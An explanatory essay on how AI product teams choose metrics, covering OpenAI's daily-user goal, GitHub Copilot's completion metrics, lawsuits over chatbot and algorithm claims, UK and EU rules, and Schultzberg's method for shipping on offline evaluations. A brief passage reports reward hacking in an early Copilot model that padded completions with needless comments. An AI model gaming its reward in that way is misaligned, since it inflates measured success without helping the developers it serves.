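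Teams that want a simple dashboard may choose a metric that hides what they need to fix. One participant who worked on content moderation said the team had reported F₁ because it gave colleagues a single number. F₁ is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of flagged posts that deserved flagging and recall is the share of offending posts that the system caught. A system that catches every offending post but is wrong in half of its flags scores 0.67, as does one that flags only offending posts but misses half of them. The first should flag fewer posts and the second should flag more, but the team can't tell from the score which system it has.

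Another participant said a company chose to measure "groundedness", which is whether the customer's documents support an answer. Colleagues had decided that relevance was too hard to measure, and groundedness drew the fewest objections. The participant asked what would happen if the score was 0.5. The best answer was that the team would "monitor for trends", and nobody would say whether a bad enough score would make the company withdraw the product.

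Van der Maden and colleagues treat this mainly as a problem of diagnosis, and recommend changing one component at a time and recording the effect. That would help the team with the patronising chatbot, but not with groundedness, where no one had agreed to act on a bad result. Someone is usually responsible for meeting a sales target, but a quality score with no owner and no agreed threshold is easy to ignore, particularly just before a launch. Another participant said that when testers reported problems late in development, the response was to release the product and "deal with it later".

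The study relies on what people said about their own work, and its participants were probably more interested in evaluation than most. Its recommendations come from teams in the sample that seemed to be doing well, and nobody has tested those recommendations against an alternative. But its findings are consistent with a larger Microsoft study of 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, which van der Maden and colleagues summarise. That study found that only 36.3% of teams had proper ways to evaluate their products, while 46.5% reported choosing metrics ad hoc. Many AI products therefore may not be finely tuned to any measure of quality, which gives the numbers a company already tracks well, such as usage and revenue, more influence over what teams build.

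### OpenAI's 5% goal

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience-measurement firm to track how often people used the product each hour, day, week and month. This was controversial because staff were used to judging their work by whether a new model impressed people, and some asked why it mattered if anyone used it. By April 2025, the rate at which people came back daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

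In August 2025, after the failed GPT-4o update, OpenAI published *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for*, which says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for". It adds that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked, and announces reminders to take a break during long sessions.

In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees, writing that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the account of the message to four employees who could see it on Slack.

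The goal doesn't contradict the August statement, which mentions return visits. Counting daily users also has an advantage over counting minutes, because someone who gets an answer in 30 seconds counts as much as someone who talks to the chatbot for six hours. A team therefore gains nothing by prolonging a conversation unless that makes the person more likely to return the next day. Break reminders don't necessarily lower the daily count.

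But a company can raise its daily user count in different ways. Suppose the average monthly user opens ChatGPT on 10 days out of 30. OpenAI could reach its goal by attracting 5% more people with the same habits, or by getting its existing users to open it on 10.5 days instead of 10. An extra visit might mean that someone has found a new use for the product, or that a notification made them curious. Lim has seen teams elsewhere add needless prompts and games to raise daily users, which brought people back to an app that had nothing useful for them.

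The goal can also conflict with finishing a task quickly. OpenAI notes in its statement that ChatGPT can now book an appointment or summarise an inbox while the user is away. If someone used to open the app on three days to plan a party and now plans it in one visit, they are better off but the count falls.

The two aims differ mainly in how precisely OpenAI is known to have stated them. The growth goal had a percentage and a deadline, while the August statement gives no figure for how often people do what they came for and doesn't explain how the company would know. OpenAI may well have had such a figure internally. The reporters don't describe the memo's other goals, say whether OpenAI reached the 5%, or link any particular change in ChatGPT to that target. But if growth was the only goal in the memo with a number, then under the multitask model a team with limited time would probably put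 its effort into growth.

### Counting the code that stays

GitHub Copilot suggests code as a developer types, and the developer can accept or ignore each suggestion. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimised Copilot for acceptance rate, the share of suggestions that developers accept. It later realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions.

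A short suggestion is easier to get right. Suppose Copilot can offer either the next 10 characters, which developers accept 60% of the time, or a block of 200 characters, which they accept 25% of the time. A team with an acceptance-rate target will prefer the short one. But even if developers keep all the short suggestions they accept, each one offered adds an average of only 6 characters to the code. If they keep 80% of the text in the long ones they accept, each one offered adds 40. The short suggestions may save the developer only a few keystrokes on a line they already had in mind.

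GitHub began to optimise for how many suggested characters developers accept and keep, alongside the acceptance rate and other measures. Counting kept characters gives no credit for suggestions that a developer accepts but deletes after reading them properly. In October 2025, the company reported that its new model had raised accepted and kept characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. If developers saw as many suggestions as before, the text kept per accepted suggestion rose by only about 7%, and most of the gain came from developers accepting more often.

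Counting retained characters gives a team a reason to make suggestions longer. An early version of the new model wrote long completions with too many comments. GitHub describes this as reward hacking and fixed it by penalising unnecessary comments. It doesn't say whether retained characters were part of the reward that caused the problem, but the new count could reward the same habit, because comments can't break the program and are easy to leave in place. Like Cursor's measure of kept edits, it can also count bad code as a success, since bad code can survive for months.

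GitHub still recommends the old measure, acceptance rate, to its customers. It lists the rate among the key metrics in its guide to running a Copilot trial, as a reflection of relevance and trust, and says in its dashboard guide that a rising rate suggests increasing trust and usefulness. The rate is a reasonable measure for a manager who wants to know whether a team finds the tool relevant at all. It would be a poor target, because developers can raise it by accepting everything and deleting what they don't want.

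### When a number should overrule an opinion

Product managers often defend targets by arguing that the alternative is worse. Without an agreed number, the most senior person or the best speaker tends to win a disagreement. One participant in a study by van der Maden and colleagues described evaluation as "95% communication", in which the people who communicate well win. Without a target, OpenAI's early researchers, who asked why usage mattered, could have gone on building demonstrations that impressed one another.

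An experiment can let a junior engineer with an unfashionable idea prove a director wrong. Microsoft runs thousands of experiments a year across products such as Bing, Skype and Office. *A dirty dozen* (2017), which discusses a paper by Dmitriev and colleagues, quotes them as saying that it is not uncommon for a single experiment to affect annual revenue by millions of dollars. Changes that increase Microsoft's revenue may not be good for its users, but effects this large show how much a company can lose by trusting its managers' taste.

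The defence works when both sides accept, before the test, that the number measures what they disagree about. Suppose a director at Dana's bank thinks customers want a detailed form for disputing a charge, and a new designer thinks more of them would finish a short one. The bank can try both forms and count how many customers file a valid dispute. If the short form clearly leads to more valid disputes, and no group of customers does worse with it, the director should accept it.

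A number can't settle an argument about something it doesn't measure. Specialists disliked how the GPT-4o update treated people, and a rise in return visits didn't address their objection, yet OpenAI went with the metrics. Targets therefore favour whoever has evidence on the dashboard, which isn't always the junior or less powerful side.

Senior staff also usually choose what goes on the dashboard. An engineer at OpenAI could use an experiment to show that one feature brings back more daily users than another, but not to show that daily users were the wrong thing to pursue. Staff need another way to challenge the target itself. At the money-transfer company, Lim's colleagues held a "Metric Tension Review" every two months, where each team presented a number that looked good but was questionable, for example because its definition was doubtful or its growth was misleading. Lim reports that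 the reviews uncovered bugs and led the company to reset its goals several times. This is one employee's account, but such a meeting takes little time. At Dana's bank, it would give the engineer who wanted to fix the missing disputes a chance to explain why the fix would lower the grade.

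## Legal exposure from metrics and the claims built on them

A rare failure may barely change a company's average score, but the affected customer can still sue, and a regulator can still ask about it. Suppose a bank checks a million of its AI assistant's conversations against its compliance rules and 99.5% pass, leaving 5,000 that fail. If one of those customers goes to court, the judge will want to know what the assistant told that customer, which the pass rate doesn't show.

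Failures also tend to cluster. If 20,000 of the million conversations are about disputed charges, and all 5,000 failures are among them, the assistant fails a quarter of the customers who dispute a charge. An auditor who read 300 conversations chosen at random from the million would have a 22% chance of finding no failures. If the auditor read 300 conversations about disputed charges instead, about 75 would be failures. The count also depends on who does the checking. If an AI judge counted 5,000 failures but catches only half of the real ones, the true total is 10,000, and Dana's chat would probably be among those it missed.

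The CFPB cited a saving of $0.70 per chat. At that rate, a million chats save the bank $700,000, or $140 for each of the 5,000 failures. Most failures will cost the bank nothing, because the customer spots the mistake or never complains. But some laws set penalties per violation. Texas's consumer protection law allows up to $10,000 for each one, according to Privacy World (2024), so 5,000 violations could cost $50 million. The real figure would almost certainly be far lower, because a chat can fail an internal check without breaking any law, and a court doesn't have to impose the maximum.

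A good average can still help a company in court. Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the company didn't take reasonable care, and records of thorough testing are evidence that it did. Those records are much less useful if the company broke a specific promise or if the average was misleading.

### Advertising an error rate

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals software that drafts summaries of patients' records. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000 (a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact). In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with the company. His office had alleged that the advertised figures were probably inaccurate and deceptive, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*.

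A severe error rate below 1 in 100,000 means little unless the company explains what it counted. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. If the rate is per summary, 5.4 million of them should contain fewer than 54 severe errors. If it is per statement, and a typical summary contains 30 statements, the same rate allows up to 1,620. Both numbers also depend on which errors the company calls severe.

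The claim would also take a lot of work to check. A reviewer who reads *n* summaries and finds no severe errors can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To support a claim of less than 1 in 100,000 per summary, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours. A company could have a model do most of the reading, but the result would then depend on how many errors the model missed.

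Under the settlement, Pieces must either define its metrics clearly in its advertising or, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, have an independent auditor substantiate them. The company paid no penalty. The agreement runs for five years, though Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that the attorney general could end it after one. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and insisted that it had stated its rate accurately. The settlement didn't establish the true rate, so nobody outside the company knows whether the advertised rate was wrong.

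The US Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Workado, which sells software that guesses whether a person or an AI model wrote a passage. Workado claimed more than 98% accuracy across all types of AI-generated text, according to the Federal Register (2025). The FTC alleged in April 2025 that independent testing on general-purpose content had found only 53% accuracy. Tossing a coin would score 50% if half the test passages were written by AI.

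According to the FTC's complaint, the detector's underlying model had been trained only to classify academic writing. Such a detector could score 98% on student essays and 53% on blog posts. A company that quoted the first figure to bloggers would mislead them even though its test was sound.

The FTC made its order final on 28 August 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Workado may not advertise its detector's accuracy without "competent and reliable evidence". It has to keep that evidence, and it had to email customers about the settlement. Because Workado settled, no court ruled on the allegations.

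Neither company has to make its product more accurate. Both can keep publishing figures if they can explain or support them, but the easiest way to comply is to publish none, which would leave buyers knowing less.

### A wrong answer about a bereavement fare

A company can also be liable for what its chatbot tells one person. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that someone who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, then applied in time. The airline refused because its policy excluded applications made after travel.

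British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided the case in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal replied that customers had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another. A third defence, based on the airline's terms, failed because Air Canada never gave the tribunal a copy of the relevant terms.

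Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (Two slips in the tribunal's addition seem to have cost Moffatt C$20.)

Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada was negligent, not just that its chatbot's answer was wrong. The tribunal found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but the airline had provided no information about how the chatbot worked. A company that could show it had tested its answers on refunds, and corrected mistakes quickly, would have a better defence. An overall accuracy of 99.5% would help less if nobody had checked the answers on bereavement fares. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a simple factual error about the airline's own policy, so a customer who relied on a vaguer answer might find it harder to win.

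The conversation would have looked like a success by most support metrics. The chatbot gave a clear answer with a link, and Moffatt bought two tickets. Moffatt phoned the airline the same day, but the call was to ask how large the discount was. The company would not have known from the chat that it had just created a legal claim.

A message to a bank's chatbot can also trigger duties under financial law. The CFPB warned in its 2023 report that a chatbot might not recognise when a customer was invoking a federal right, and that the bank could break the law as a result. US credit card customers generally have 60 days from the first bill showing a charge to dispute it in writing, and they can withhold the disputed amount while the bank investigates. Dana withheld her $240 because she believed the bank was investigating. If the bank accepts disputes through its chat, her message may have been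 valid notice, in which case the bank failed to investigate a dispute it doesn't know it received.

The report didn't give Americans a right to speak to a person, but EU law now gives customers that right for some financial services. Under a 2023 directive that has applied since 19 June 2026, customers who buy a financial service at a distance can ask for and get human help if the company uses online tools such as chatbots. The right covers the period before the contract and, "in justified cases", the period after it. A customer who wants a loan explained before signing has a clear claim to human help, while someone in Dana's position would have to show that her case was justified. EU data protection law separately lets people ask for human review of certain fully automated decisions with serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan.

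These rights limit how far a company can go to raise its containment rate. A bank that answered every request for a person with another automated reply would clearly risk violating them. Putting the button for reaching a person at the bottom of a menu is harder to judge, since customers who keep looking can still find it.

### When a forecast becomes a target

Internal targets can become evidence even if the company never publishes them. UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, owns naviHealth, whose software nH Predict forecasts how long an older patient will need to stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. It compares the patient with six million others in a database.

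According to internal documents obtained by Ross and Herman (*Finalist*, 2023), reporters for the health news site STAT, naviHealth set its case managers a goal in 2022 of keeping stays within 3% of the forecast, then narrowed it to less than 1% in 2023. The company calculated the figure across all of a manager's patients. If nH Predict forecast a total of 100 days for ten patients, their combined stays could be no more than 101 days. If one caught pneumonia and needed eight extra days, the other nine would have to leave a combined seven days early.

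The 2023 goal also included short stays, which happen when patients choose to recover at home or go back to hospital quickly. If a patient who was expected to stay ten days returned to hospital after two, that would apparently free eight days for the others, and the manager's figure would improve because the patient's recovery had gone badly.

A target like this also makes the forecast look accurate. Suppose a patient needs 25 days of care, nH Predict forecasts 17, and the insurer stops paying on day 17. If the patient can't afford to stay, the record shows a 17-day stay and a perfect forecast. Adding such records to the database would make future forecasts shorter.

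Three former case managers told Ross and Herman that supervisors pressed them hard to meet the goal. One of them, Amber Lynch, said the company had fired her for missing performance targets, including this one, and for late paperwork. UnitedHealth replied that the goal was one of several measures, that it prompted supervisors to look for reasons, and that they did not apply it to individual patients' care.

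Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. The insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*).

The lawsuit is best known for alleging that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the plaintiffs base this figure on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The other 99,800 denials could all have been right, or nearly all wrong. People with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, so 90% is probably too high for denials as a whole.

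The 0.2% figure is weak as well. The complaint takes it from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which are a different kind of insurance from the Medicare Advantage plans at issue. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, gives a better comparison. In 2023, patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of Medicare Advantage denials of advance approval and won more than 80% of those appeals. These figures are still worrying, but they cover many insurers and kinds of treatment, so they don't isolate the effect of nH Predict.

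UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that naviHealth's roughly 2,000 care coordinators can approve care but not deny it. Only its medical directors, about 122 doctors, can issue a denial, and the company says they assess each patient against Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the forecast to plan for a patient's discharge and to help schedule reviews of whether the patient still qualifies for care.

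That last use matters even if the rest of the account is correct, because a forecast that determines when someone reviews a case can affect the number of denials. In at least one case, a medical director also cited the forecast directly. In 2019 nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, who was 85 and had a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave after 16.6 days. Records obtained by Ross and Herman show that a naviHealth medical director referred to that number in arguing that she no longer qualified. Her insurer stopped paying on day 17, and a federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative" and ruled that she was owed the money. But Walter had a different insurer, and UnitedHealth didn't yet own naviHealth, so her case doesn't show what happened to UnitedHealth's own customers later.

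The court has not decided who is right. In February 2025 it dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The surviving claims rest on UnitedHealth's contract, which promised that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. UnitedHealth could win even if its targets put unreasonable pressure on staff, provided doctors really made the decisions.

In *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), a magistrate judge in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs documents on nH Predict's development goals, its expected savings and how the company evaluated its care coordinators. UnitedHealth must also hand over reviews of nH Predict by its internal AI Review Board. It does not have to hand over the source code or data, because the judge did not consider them relevant to the contract.

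The judge cited a US Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for this type of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase doesn't show which denials were wrong. In September 2026, the judge let UnitedHealth amend its answer to the lawsuit and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts (*Scheduling Order*, 2026).

### Time spent, in front of a jury

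In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury heard evidence about engagement targets and found against Meta and Google. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old known in court as Kaley, said she had used YouTube from age six and Instagram from age eleven, and that both had damaged her mental health. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that the jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70%.

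Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed the jury Meta's internal documents. Some set out goals for increasing the time ten-year-olds spent on Instagram, according to Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026), although the app's minimum age is 13. Later ones listed "milestones" for average daily use, rising from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026, the Daily Journal reports. Lanier contrasted the documents with a statement to Congress by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that he didn't give the Instagram team goals for increasing time spent.

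Zuckerberg answered that time spent was a "proxy" for whether people found the product valuable. In a deposition for a separate case in New Mexico, he agreed that it had been one of the company's major engagement goals but said Meta had focused on other metrics since about 2017 (Fortune, 2026). Both statements could be accurate if the later milestones were only forecasts. The key question, as at naviHealth, is whether anyone was rewarded for making the forecast come true.

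The proxy defence is reasonable for most adults, who can stop using an app they don't enjoy. Zuckerberg made a similar point when he asked the jury why people would keep using a product that gave them a bad experience. The defence is weaker for a child who says she couldn't stop. Kaley testified that she ran to the bathroom at school to check how many likes her posts had received, and those checks would have counted towards Instagram's daily use.

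The companies also argued that her problems had other causes. Her medical records described abuse at home, and her therapist had never noted social media as a factor. The jury only had to find that her compulsive use had been a "substantial factor" in the harm and that defects in the apps' design were to blame. The apps didn't have to be the only cause. Her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay and endless scrolling because US law largely protects websites from liability for what their users post.

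The verdict therefore doesn't make it unlawful to set a target for time spent. Jurors don't publish their reasons, so nobody can tell how much the documents influenced them. Such documents may matter most for punitive damages, which in California require proof of malice, oppression or fraud, because a company that set out to keep children online longer will find it harder to call the result an accident.

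In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict against Meta and Google (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Both companies had appealed by mid-July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). About 2,000 similar cases were pending when the trial ended, so the appeal will matter for far more than Kaley's $6 million award.

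The plaintiffs in the wrongful-death suits against OpenAI make a similar argument about a chatbot. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company in San Francisco. They allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to encourage emotional dependence, rushed its safety testing and later loosened its rules on conversations about self-harm to increase engagement. Seven more suits followed that November, four of them over deaths. Proving these allegations would require evidence about why OpenAI made its decisions. The families' lawyers will want material like the employees' accounts of the role of return visits in the GPT-4o update, and the later memo with a goal of 5% more daily users.

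OpenAI denied responsibility in its response to the Raine family. It said that Adam had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, that he had breached its terms by bypassing its safeguards, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The count of those replies is relevant to whether the safeguards worked at all, but it has the same weakness as the bank's 99.5%, because the family's claim is about the other replies.

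OpenAI may also find it harder than Meta to argue that it isn't responsible for content, since ChatGPT writes its own answers. But the plaintiffs in each case still have to prove that those answers contributed to a death, which is difficult when the person was already unwell.

### Duties to monitor what happens to customers

In all these cases, somebody had to complain before anyone examined the metric. A few laws instead require companies to monitor results themselves.

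The UK's Consumer Duty, a set of rules from the Financial Conduct Authority, comes closest to requiring companies to measure user outcomes. It has applied since 31 July 2023 to financial products on sale, and since 31 July 2024 to older products no longer on sale. Firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and avoid causing them foreseeable harm. They must also monitor the outcomes customers get and check whether some groups do worse. At least once a year, the firm's board must assess whether those outcomes are good.

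If Dana's bank were British, a dashboard of average grades, containment and thumbs-up clicks would probably not satisfy the rules. None of these numbers shows whether customers' disputes were opened, or whether customers with limited English did worse than others, which a firm must check. The bank would need to compare the assistant's promises with the bank's records and split the results by customer group.

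The FCA doesn't expect firms to abandon proxies. Its guidance suggests using evidence such as complaints, customer feedback and reviews of individual files. A bank could reasonably defend a dashboard if it had checked the numbers against a sample of real cases and acted on what it found. Complaint numbers need checking too, since a firm can reduce them by making it harder to complain. The rules address this by forbidding unreasonable barriers in customer support. Hiding the "talk to a person" button could count as such a barrier, although the FCA doesn't require every firm to offer a phone line.

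Customers can't sue a firm simply for breaching the Consumer Duty. They can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation, and the FCA can investigate and fine the firm. The duty's strictness in practice therefore depends heavily on how closely the FCA monitors firms.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, which include those used for credit scoring and health insurance pricing, to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy throughout their life. The provider must state the accuracy metrics in the instructions. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs after it goes on sale.

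Dashboard metrics could come closer to satisfying these provisions than to satisfying the Consumer Duty. The Act doesn't specify which accuracy metric to use, or require proof that the metric predicts what happens to the people affected. A credit-scoring company might accurately report how well its model predicts missed payments without finding out what happened to people it wrongly turned down. But as with the Consumer Duty, good averages aren't enough, because Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report any serious incident, usually within 15 days of learning about it.

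Most of the AI Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. An ordinary customer service chatbot isn't usually high-risk, so its provider's main duty under the Act is to make sure people know they are talking to a machine.

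Companies have fair objections to duties like these. Following up on customers costs money and may involve collecting more personal data about them. It also creates records that can be used in court. The judge in UnitedHealth's case, for example, ordered the company to produce its AI Review Board's documents. A cautious lawyer might advise a company to measure less, but that would be risky. Air Canada had no evidence to offer about its chatbot's accuracy and lost its case. British banks don't have that option, because failing to monitor outcomes is itself a breach.

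## Testing whether a metric predicts the outcome it stands for

A company that tracks what happens to its customers, as British banks must, can use those outcomes to check its dashboard scores. It should compare many past product changes to see whether the ones that raised a score also improved the outcome. Most teams do the easier check of whether the score matches an expert's rating of individual conversations.

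### Right about conversations, wrong about changes

Suppose half the chats at Dana's bank are about simple problems and half are about hard ones. The team tests two changes to the assistant. One makes it ask "Are we all set?" at the end of each chat. The other makes it check that a dispute exists before telling the customer that it does. Each cell shows the AI judge's average grade and the share of problems solved.

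| Version | Simple problems | Hard problems | All chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 90, 90% solved | 70, 50% solved | 80, 70% solved |
| Asks "Are we all set?" | 93, 90% solved | 73, 50% solved | 83, 70% solved |
| Checks disputes | 89, 94% solved | 69, 54% solved | 79, 74% solved |

One change raises the grade without solving more problems, and the other solves more problems but lowers the grade. A team that checked the grade against outcomes chat by chat would still conclude that it works, because in all three versions, chats with higher grades are much more likely to end in a solved problem.

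Improving a metric can worsen the outcome it predicts. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed them. When the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo in the late 1980s, patients who took the drugs died at more than twice the rate of those who took the placebo.

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) borrows the term "trial-level surrogacy" from clinical trials to describe what a product team needs from a score. A score has this property if the effects of product changes on the score predict their effects on the outcome. Each product change is treated as a trial. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, proves that a score can have trial-level surrogacy without being closely linked to the outcome among individual users, and vice versa.

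The proof uses two invented products. In the first, every change raises the score by one or two points, and the outcome depends only on the score. But a higher score goes with better outcomes after some changes and worse outcomes after others, so the size of the rise does not predict whether users gained. In the second, each change moves the score and the outcome by the same amount, but among users of the same version the two vary independently. The score then predicts the effect of every change perfectly, even though it can't identify which of those users did well. A judge that often misgrades single chats may therefore still compare versions well.

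### Removing the noise from past tests

To test whether an evaluation score predicts the outcome it stands for, a team needs a record of past changes that went through both an offline evaluation and an A/B test. For each change, the team records the estimated effects on the score and the outcome, with a margin of error for each.

Schultzberg's running example is a customer support assistant. The score is the share of test replies that correctly resolve the customer's request, and the outcome is the share of problems solved without a human or a repeat contact within seven days. The true effects on the score have a variance of 4, so a typical change moves it by about 2 percentage points. The true effects on the outcome have a variance of 0.09, so a typical change moves it by about 0.3 points. The squared correlation between the two sets of effects is 0.6, so effects on the score account for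 60% of the variation in effects on the outcome.

The team sees only estimates, because each test uses a limited number of conversations or users. If the noise has a variance of 1 in the offline evaluation and 0.09 in the A/B test, the observed variances rise to 5 and 0.18. Noise on one side is unrelated to noise on the other, so it leaves the covariance unchanged at about 0.465. The squared correlation that the team observes is therefore

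0.465² / (5 × 0.18) = 0.24.

A team that stopped there might throw away a useful score. But it knows roughly how noisy its tests are, so it can subtract the noise from each variance:

0.465² / ((5 − 1) × (0.18 − 0.09)) = 0.6.

The correction needs a lot of data, so a team with a dozen past tests can't learn much from it. In Schultzberg's simulations with 200 past changes, it removed most of the bias. But when the variance of the noise was twice that of the real effects, the estimate of a true value of 0.5 was off by about 0.28 in a typical run.

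### When to ship, test or kill a change

The same numbers give a forecast for a new change. If the offline score moves by *x* points, the expected effect on the outcome is

*m*(*x*) = average past effect on the outcome + slope × (*x* − average past effect on the score).

The slope is the covariance divided by the sum of the variance of the score effects and the noise variance of the new evaluation, here 0.465 / (4 + 1) = 0.093. A noisier evaluation makes the slope flatter and moves the forecast closer to the average effect of past changes. In the example, past changes raised the score by 0.5 points and the outcome by 0.05 points on average. The true effect varies around the forecast with a standard deviation of about 0.22.

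If a new prompt raises the score by 2 points, the forecast gain in solved problems is 0.19 points. Assuming effects follow a normal distribution, there is a 19% chance that the prompt does nothing or makes things worse. If the score rises by 3 points, the forecast gain is 0.28 points and that chance falls to just under 10%.

Under Schultzberg's rule, a change ships without an A/B test if that chance is at most 10%, is dropped if the chance of any improvement is at most 10%, and otherwise goes to an A/B test. The table shows how the rule treats new changes when the link between score and outcome is weaker or stronger than in the example.

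| Squared correlation of true effects | Score gain needed to ship | Shipped | Killed | Sent to an A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97.0% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27.3% | 16.0% | 56.7% |

Even a score that accounts for 90% of the variation in real effects replaces fewer than half of the live tests, mainly because most changes are small. The rule limits how often shipped changes fail, but not how much damage those failures do. Because it is based on the average effect across users, a change that helps most people and badly harms a few can pass.

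### How a record of past changes can mislead

The rule depends most on the assumption that the next change will resemble the past ones. Suppose prompt edits tend to lower both the score and the outcome a little, and switching to a new model tends to raise both a lot. A chart of all the changes will show a strong relationship even if the score doesn't predict which prompt edits are good. Schultzberg constructs an example in which the squared correlation between score and outcome is zero within each of two kinds of change, but 0.81 when the two are combined. A team should therefore decide which kinds of change to group together before it looks at the results, although splitting the changes leaves fewer in each group.

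A team can also create a false link between a score and an outcome by scoring the same conversations that its A/B test measures. If one version happens to get easier customers, both the score and the outcome will look better. In one simulation, moderately correlated errors of this kind raised the estimated figure from 0.60 to 0.98, and the share of shipped changes that failed rose above the promised 10%.

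When a fifth of all changes followed a different relationship between metric and outcome, and nobody knew which ones, Schultzberg's method still estimated the overall correlation almost correctly, but 26% of the changes shipped using it failed. AI judges add another risk because their errors can differ between the old and new versions.

A team that uses the rule to ship high-scoring changes without live tests also loses the evidence that would show the rule has stopped working, because it no longer sees what those changes do to users. These high-scoring changes are where Goodhart's law is most likely to cause trouble. Schultzberg simulated this by making very large score gains stop improving outcomes partway through the simulation. The share of shipped changes that failed rose to 31%, and monitoring the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of runs.

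The remedy is to audit some of the changes that would ship under the rule. The company releases the change but keeps a small random group of users on the old version, so the audit doesn't delay the launch. When the simulated team audited 40% of these changes, it detected the problem in 96% of runs. That audit rate is high for a rule meant to reduce testing, and Schultzberg leaves the best rate as an open question.

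Schultzberg tried the method on real data from Upworthy, a website known for headlines that tease the reader. Its public archive records thousands of A/B tests of headlines. After exclusions, 183 headline changes remained. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was the share of people who clicked.

Effects on clarity accounted for only 2.3% of the variation in effects on clicks, even after the noise correction. A headline would have needed to gain 134 points on a 100-point scale to ship without a test, so under the rule all 183 went to an A/B test. This is reassuring about the rule, which didn't let a weak predictor replace testing, but it is weak evidence against AI judges. A headline can win clicks by withholding the information that the judge rewarded, so readers may have been better off with the clear headlines that lost.

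### When offline scores have predicted live results

Meta has the best evidence that an offline score can forecast live tests, and an example of how one can fail. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict whether a chatbot's user would return within six hours. They combined its score with three other features known before launch, including whether the new chatbot was in a higher, lower or equal capability tier. They then froze the formula and compared its forecasts with 113 results from eight later experiments.

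| | Raw score | Frozen formula |
|---|---|---|
| Firm forecasts | 72 | 75 |
| Confirmed by the live test | 24 | 58 |
| Live test inconclusive | 17 | 17 |
| Contradicted by the live test | 31 | 0 |

All 31 contradictions came from comparisons between models of different tiers, where the raw score nearly always ranked the models in the wrong order. Among models of the same tier, the raw score had no contradictions and the formula was barely better, with 25 of its 42 firm forecasts confirmed, compared with 23 of 40 for the raw score. The same score can therefore rank prompt edits correctly but model swaps incorrectly, which is why Schultzberg keeps different kinds of change separate.

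Li and colleagues computed every forecast before its experiment began, which makes the result much stronger than a correlation found afterwards. However, they decided to split the results by tier only after seeing them. Their tool predicts engagement, which they warn is not the same as user welfare. Forecasting a metric accurately, like the 0.95 correlation for Meta's heart reactions, doesn't show that the metric is worth raising.

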